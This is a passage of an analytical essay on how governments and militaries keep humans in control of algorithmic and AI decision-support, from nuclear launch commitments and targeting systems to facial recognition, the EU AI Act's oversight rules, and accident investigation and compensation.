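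One anonymous source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war", and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. A mistaken search of a Chinese ship need not lead to fighting. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly concluded that the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea under American surveillance until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found no such ingredients. The two governments quarrelled, but nobody fired. An armed boarding without China's consent, in the middle of a war, would have been more dangerous.

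### What governments have promised

Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The commitments differ in how much of the process they cover.

| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions | A later administration can replace it, and it does not say which actions are critical |
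| US–China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning systems, intelligence and conventional attacks |
| US defence act, December 2024 | A policy that AI should not undermine the need for people to carry out the president's nuclear decisions | It states a policy and sets no penalty for breaking it |
| British policy, 2022 | Human political control of nuclear weapons at all times | It allows AI elsewhere in the nuclear system |
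| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Human control over nuclear command systems that use AI | It binds nobody, and the United States and Russia voted against it |

France has endorsed wording almost identical to the American review's. That wording goes further than the US–China statement because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the order to fire. But it requires only that a human be in the loop, and the analyst who asked the chatbot about the ship would have met that requirement. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a bill to deny funding for any automated system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

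Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the 2024 statement after five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, according to Brookings. Its main value may be political, because a government that automated its launch decision would now be breaking a public promise. Neither country gave up much by making the statement, since neither had said it wanted to automate that decision.

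Lin doubts that states can agree on binding limits, because even very intrusive inspections could not verify them. Inspectors can count missiles, but a country could install different software the day after they left. He thinks each state should instead limit its own use of AI to tasks where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the results and there are clear ways to check them. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets those conditions, but deciding whether an attack has begun does not, because the consequences are enormous and people have hardly any time for review.

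The promises also barely address how a nuclear war would probably begin. Lin considers it much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start with a surprise nuclear attack. Brookings therefore proposes extending the ban on AI decisions to conventional strikes against nuclear weapons. This rule would have covered the air strikes on Cuba that Kennedy rejected, but not an armed boarding of a Chinese ship.

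## What a person needs in order to control a machine's decisions

Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons resemble rules that many governments already apply to software in courts, police forces and welfare offices. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes on its own, fourteen stress that officials can overrule the machine, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. The policies rarely cite evidence that people can do the required checking, and Green argues that most of the evidence shows they can't.

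### When an oversight rule does harm

Police officers using live facial recognition in London thought the software's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant, they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release. Those overrides may be justified, since a judge may consider things the software leaves out. It is harder to justify judges often treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, another finding Green cites.

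More seriously, he argues that an oversight rule makes a poor system look safe and shifts the blame for its errors to the person checking it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software and the police chief both blamed the officers, and the chief said that facial recognition had not failed. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, which meant the department was knowingly relying on its officers to reject nearly every match.

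One of Green's own sources provides evidence against his view. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use software that scores the risk to a child when someone reports possible neglect. A fault made the software show some wrong scores for a time, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. The staff could also read the report and the family's records. Green accepts that better arrangements might improve oversight, but says that how much they could improve it is an open question.

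### Stopping, choosing and working together

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the theory of computation to distinguish between arrangements that are all called "human in the loop". They start from an "oracle machine", an imaginary computer that can send a question to an outside source, in this case a person, and continue with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different results.

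| Arrangement | Real questions | A route planner of this kind | Term in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, but the person can stop the machine | Shows one route to accept or reject | Total function |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Shows several routes to choose from | Many-one reduction |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | Works out the destination, stops and route with the driver | Turing reduction |

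Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, in which a person answers questions along the way, because the person can see more of how the machine reaches its result and can influence it earlier. A machine could in theory replace a fixed set of questions with one list of options at the end, but twenty yes-or-no questions would produce more than a million options, too many for anyone to read.

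They also group failures by source, which can be the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person or outside pressures such as bad laws. They find all five kinds in the Uber crash in Tempe, where the car's only alert came too late for anyone to react.

For weapons, the ranking can mislead. The formal definition does not count stopping the machine as a result, so an officer who can only veto a strike is a trivial monitor. But in war, not firing is often the right result, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a veto can be crucial for safety. An officer who can only veto a strike on the school in Minab, but has time and a recent photograph, has more control over whether the school is destroyed than one who has a real choice, but only among three missiles that would each destroy it.

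Chiodo and colleagues also describe an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. If a person only approves the final result, it is easy to identify who approved it but hard to see how the machine reached it. If the person and the machine exchange twenty questions and answers, investigators can read them all but may be unable to tell which answer caused the harm.

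This is plausible, but they argue for it in general terms without proving it. Investigators could sometimes rerun the process with one answer changed, although the person might then have answered later questions differently too. The trade-off also concerns how easily investigators can name someone, not whether they name the right person. The officers in Detroit were easy to identify, but the department had chosen the software.

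### Information from outside the machine

A reviewer can discover a machine's error only if some other evidence contradicts its output. During the Vietnam War, the United States scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through the jungle to South Vietnam. Computers in Thailand used the sensors' signals to predict where trucks would be, and aircraft bombed those places. Kevin Baker recounts in Artificial Bureaucracy that the North Vietnamese played recordings of engines near the sensors and hung buckets of urine in trees to set off the chemical detectors.

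The US Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. The CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam. Reconnaissance flights looked for the wrecks and did not find them. Both checks worked because they did not depend on the sensors.

An explanation written by the machine is a poor substitute for an outside check. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and one in which the explanations had nothing to do with how the software worked. For a list of targets, an outside check could mean a new photograph, a public map or a call to someone who knows the area. Checking takes time and sometimes puts people at risk, so planners are tempted to accept what is already in the file.

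### Enough time, and John Fyfe's British shifts

The best-known evidence that slower approval prevents mistakes comes from John Fyfe, who had been a senior duty officer in the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia. He reported that British-led shifts had a clean record during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and described the British officers' "more reserved, conservative personalities" as having "a very positive dampening effect" on a sometimes chaotic pace.

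Other sources confirm that the British had real authority there. Ritchie, in *The RAF's Experience of Command and Control in Operation Telic*, writes that 55 British staff worked in the centre and that the American air commander was content to give British officers senior posts. The UK Ministry of Defence (2003) reported that British commanders in the region could order rapid attacks on urgent targets as intelligence arrived, so lack of permission did not slow them down.

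The comparison is still very small. Suppose one urgent strike in 50 went badly whoever was in charge, and British officers led 80 urgent strikes. They would have had about a 20 per cent chance of a perfect record by luck alone. Fyfe was also judging colleagues he had worked with. Their stricter rules may explain part of the record too. But his study does show that officers in a fast-moving war could slow down without stopping the campaign.

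How much time a reviewer needs depends on what they are checking. A reviewer can read a name in twenty seconds but needs far longer to find out whether a building has become a school. Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who has no other information to check, which seems to have been part of the problem at Minab.

### A bearable number of cases

If a proper check takes 15 minutes, one officer can do 32 in an eight-hour shift without a break. An officer given 300 cases in that shift cannot properly check most of them, even if the rules require it.

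Rare errors are also harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. People who seldom find anything give up sooner on each picture. So as a machine improves, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Giving reviewers shorter lists helps with fatigue but not with this problem, because the errors are still just as rare.

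### Training and the authority to refuse

Warning people about automation bias helps only a little, but showing them a machine's failures may help more. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 students run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. The experiment was small, and its results may not carry over to war. Skilled reviewers also take a long time to train. Ritchie notes that the RAF was short of trained targeting staff in 2003, as in earlier operations.

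A trained reviewer also needs to be able to reject the machine's decision without being punished for it. The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 per cent of the length its algorithm predicted. The company denied that the algorithm decided coverage. But an employee with such a target has very little room to disagree with the algorithm, even with full formal authority to do so.

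Paperwork can have a similar effect. Green describes agencies that require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. This discourages careless overrides, but if agreeing with the machine takes one click and overriding it takes an hour, a tired reviewer will agree. An agency could require a short written reason for either decision.

### A record of refusals

If doubts about a target are recorded in writing, such as those the analyst phoned in before the Belgrade embassy bombing, a later reviewer can see that somebody has already questioned the target. The reviewer can also see when staff resubmit a rejected target to a more willing officer on the next shift, which would otherwise go unnoticed.

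Managers could also use the record to find out who refuses most often, and reviewers would then learn to approve. Aviation deals with this problem by keeping voluntary reports of mistakes confidential. A military could similarly let safety staff see names while commanders see only totals.

### How to recognise a rubber stamp

Green notes that some European guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human almost never disagrees with the machine. A refusal rate is easy to measure, but it is not enough to show that the human is in control. In this invented example, a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong.

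| Reviewer | Refusals | Errors caught | Good recommendations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Checks carefully | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The random reviewer and the careful one have the same refusal rate. An agency that set a quota for refusals would encourage people to refuse at random.

A very low refusal rate can prove that a reviewer is missing errors if the machine's error rate is known. If a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who refuses only 10 of its decisions cannot have caught more than a tenth of the errors. The army reportedly found that Lavender's list was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, so an officer checking it would have had to refuse at least one name in ten to catch every error. But if a machine is wrong once in 10,000 cases, a reviewer is right to agree with it almost every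 time.

The better measure is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, which an organisation can estimate by planting errors. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A reviewer who misses all of 20 planted errors almost certainly catches fewer than one in seven. The organisation should also plant correct decisions to find out how often the reviewer rejects them. In targeting, the system must make it impossible for a planted case to reach a weapon. Reviewers may also catch crude fakes but miss subtler real errors.

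### The European rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these conditions binding for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, policing and border control. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop the system safely and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

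Neither provision sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases, or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Some flexibility is reasonable, because checking a job application is different from checking a passport. But the experiments with students and pilots showed that being aware of automation bias gives people little protection against it.

The strictest requirement applies to software that identifies people at a distance, such as from a street camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, national or EU lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The exemption could cover the kind of work in which Detroit's officers made their mistake.

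The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already on the market by then is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities.

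The Act would not apply to Lavender or Maven even if a European army used them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One official reason, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, is that international law already governs military activity. That law restricts attacks on civilians, but no treaty specifies how a person must check a machine's recommendation.

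### What each remedy costs

The easiest change is to the screen. Designers can have the reviewer enter a preliminary judgement before the system shows its own. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such designs on 199 people and found that they reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked these designs least, and annoyed users look for ways around them. The method also fails if the reviewer's first judgement is based on the same wrong record as the machine's.

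Software could instead search for reasons not to attack. Baker cites Jon Lindsay, the former Navy intelligence officer, who found that the military had more processes for developing targets than for checking the quality of that work. A program that looked for schools, old imagery and conflicting records would address that imbalance. Palantir's later addition to Maven is a step towards such a program.

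Such a program will also raise false alarms. If a list of 1,000 targets contained ten errors, and the program caught eight of them but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the good targets, it would produce about 58 flags. Investigating them at two hours each would take about 116 hours. The two errors it missed would then look safer than before, because the program had passed them.

A second reviewer roughly doubles the staff cost, and is worth the money only if they work from different material and do not know the first reviewer's answer. Separate checking also takes longer, and a reviewer who expects a colleague to catch errors may check less carefully.

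To protect the time for all these checks, a military could cap the number of planned targets it approves each day according to how many reviewers it has. A cap could be dangerous in a war against a capable enemy, because a rocket launcher that escapes during a review may kill soldiers or civilians an hour later. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute in London, urges armies to prepare for decentralised decisions in fast, intense conflict. A cap is therefore easier to justify for fixed buildings chosen before a war than for targets that are moving or shooting.

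Green takes not automating more seriously than any other remedy. He argues that if an agency would not trust a system without a human check, there is little evidence for trusting it with one. Before using a system, agencies should have to show in writing that it suits the task, that it improves people's decisions and that the planned oversight works, and then win public approval.

Giving up the machine means losing whatever it does well, and Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict some outcomes more accurately than officials. Armies could not publish such a justification in full, so a parliamentary committee with access to secrets would probably have to review it. Returning to manual work also would not have corrected the database entry for Minab. But an organisation that cannot provide enough time, staff or independent information must choose between using the machine unchecked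 and not using it, and calling the arrangement "human oversight" hides that choice.

### Tracing failed controls upwards

Investigators can avoid blaming the operator by default if they treat safety as a problem of control, as Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does. Regulators set limits for companies, managers for operators, and operators for machines, and each needs information from the level below to know whether the limits are working. In her view, an accident means that these controls failed to prevent a dangerous state.

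In her method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory, investigators first identify the hazard and draw this hierarchy. For each level, they ask what the people there were responsible for, what they did, what they believed about the situation and why that belief seemed reasonable. The investigators then look for problems that affected several levels, such as poor communication or pressure to save money, and recommend changes.

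At Minab, the hazard was an attack on a protected building. Even if one officer had clearly been careless, an investigator using Leveson's method would have to trace the failed controls from the analyst's unread note, through the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings, to the officials who cut staff and set the schedule.

The method takes skilled people and a lot of time. Investigators also choose where the hierarchy ends, so an investigator who stops at the company will not find the regulator's failure. The method can spread responsibility so widely that nobody answers for a reckless act, which is why just culture keeps a separate judgement for gross negligence. Little direct evidence shows that organisations using the method later have fewer accidents than those using other thorough methods.

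### Records and independent investigators

Answering Leveson's questions requires evidence that operators and managers cannot supply from memory. The European Union has required a crash recorder in all new cars since July 2024. A similar recorder for decision-support software would save what the screen showed, where each fact came from, how long the reviewer looked and what they decided. With that record, investigators could have determined whether anyone at CENTCOM opened the old image of the school.

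Recording costs little compared with a weapon, but it produces secret data that must be protected and lets managers watch their staff closely. The data can also contain the machine's mistakes. In the BlueCruise investigation, Ford's camera classified a man looking at a phone as watching the road, so a log of drivers' attention would have wrongly listed him as attentive.

Somebody other than the owner has to be able to read the records. The NTSB is separate from the regulators it criticises and can demand evidence. American law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so it has less reason to write them with a jury in mind. Its findings on the BlueCruise crashes still took about two years. No comparable body investigates American air strikes, and the general's report on Minab went to CENTCOM, the command it was about.

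### Compensation without a crime

Crootof proposes compensating the victims of wartime accidents through a system of "war torts", named after the civil wrongs for which people can claim damages in peacetime. The state whose forces caused the harm would owe compensation even if the attack was lawful and no soldier was guilty of anything. The United States can already make voluntary condolence payments, but a bereaved family has no right to one.

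Civil courts sometimes relax the usual burden of proof. Chiodo and colleagues point to British workers who developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show which employer's fibres had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made each negligent employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused, and Parliament soon made each liable for the full amount. For a family in Minab, by contrast, the cause of death is clear, but the fault lies somewhere among analysts, commanders and software that the family cannot examine.

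Compensating victims without proof of a crime would also take some pressure off investigators, who could describe an honest mistake without depriving the victims of compensation. Officers would have less reason to hide such a mistake, and prosecutors could still charge anyone who acted recklessly.

Compensation alone would be a weak deterrent, because a state might treat it as a fee for killing civilians. At $1 million for each of the 157 people Airwars has named, the United States would owe $157 million for the school strike, a small sum compared with the cost of the war. States would also have to agree to pay, and families would have to show which state fired the missile, and that is difficult while the state withholds its findings.
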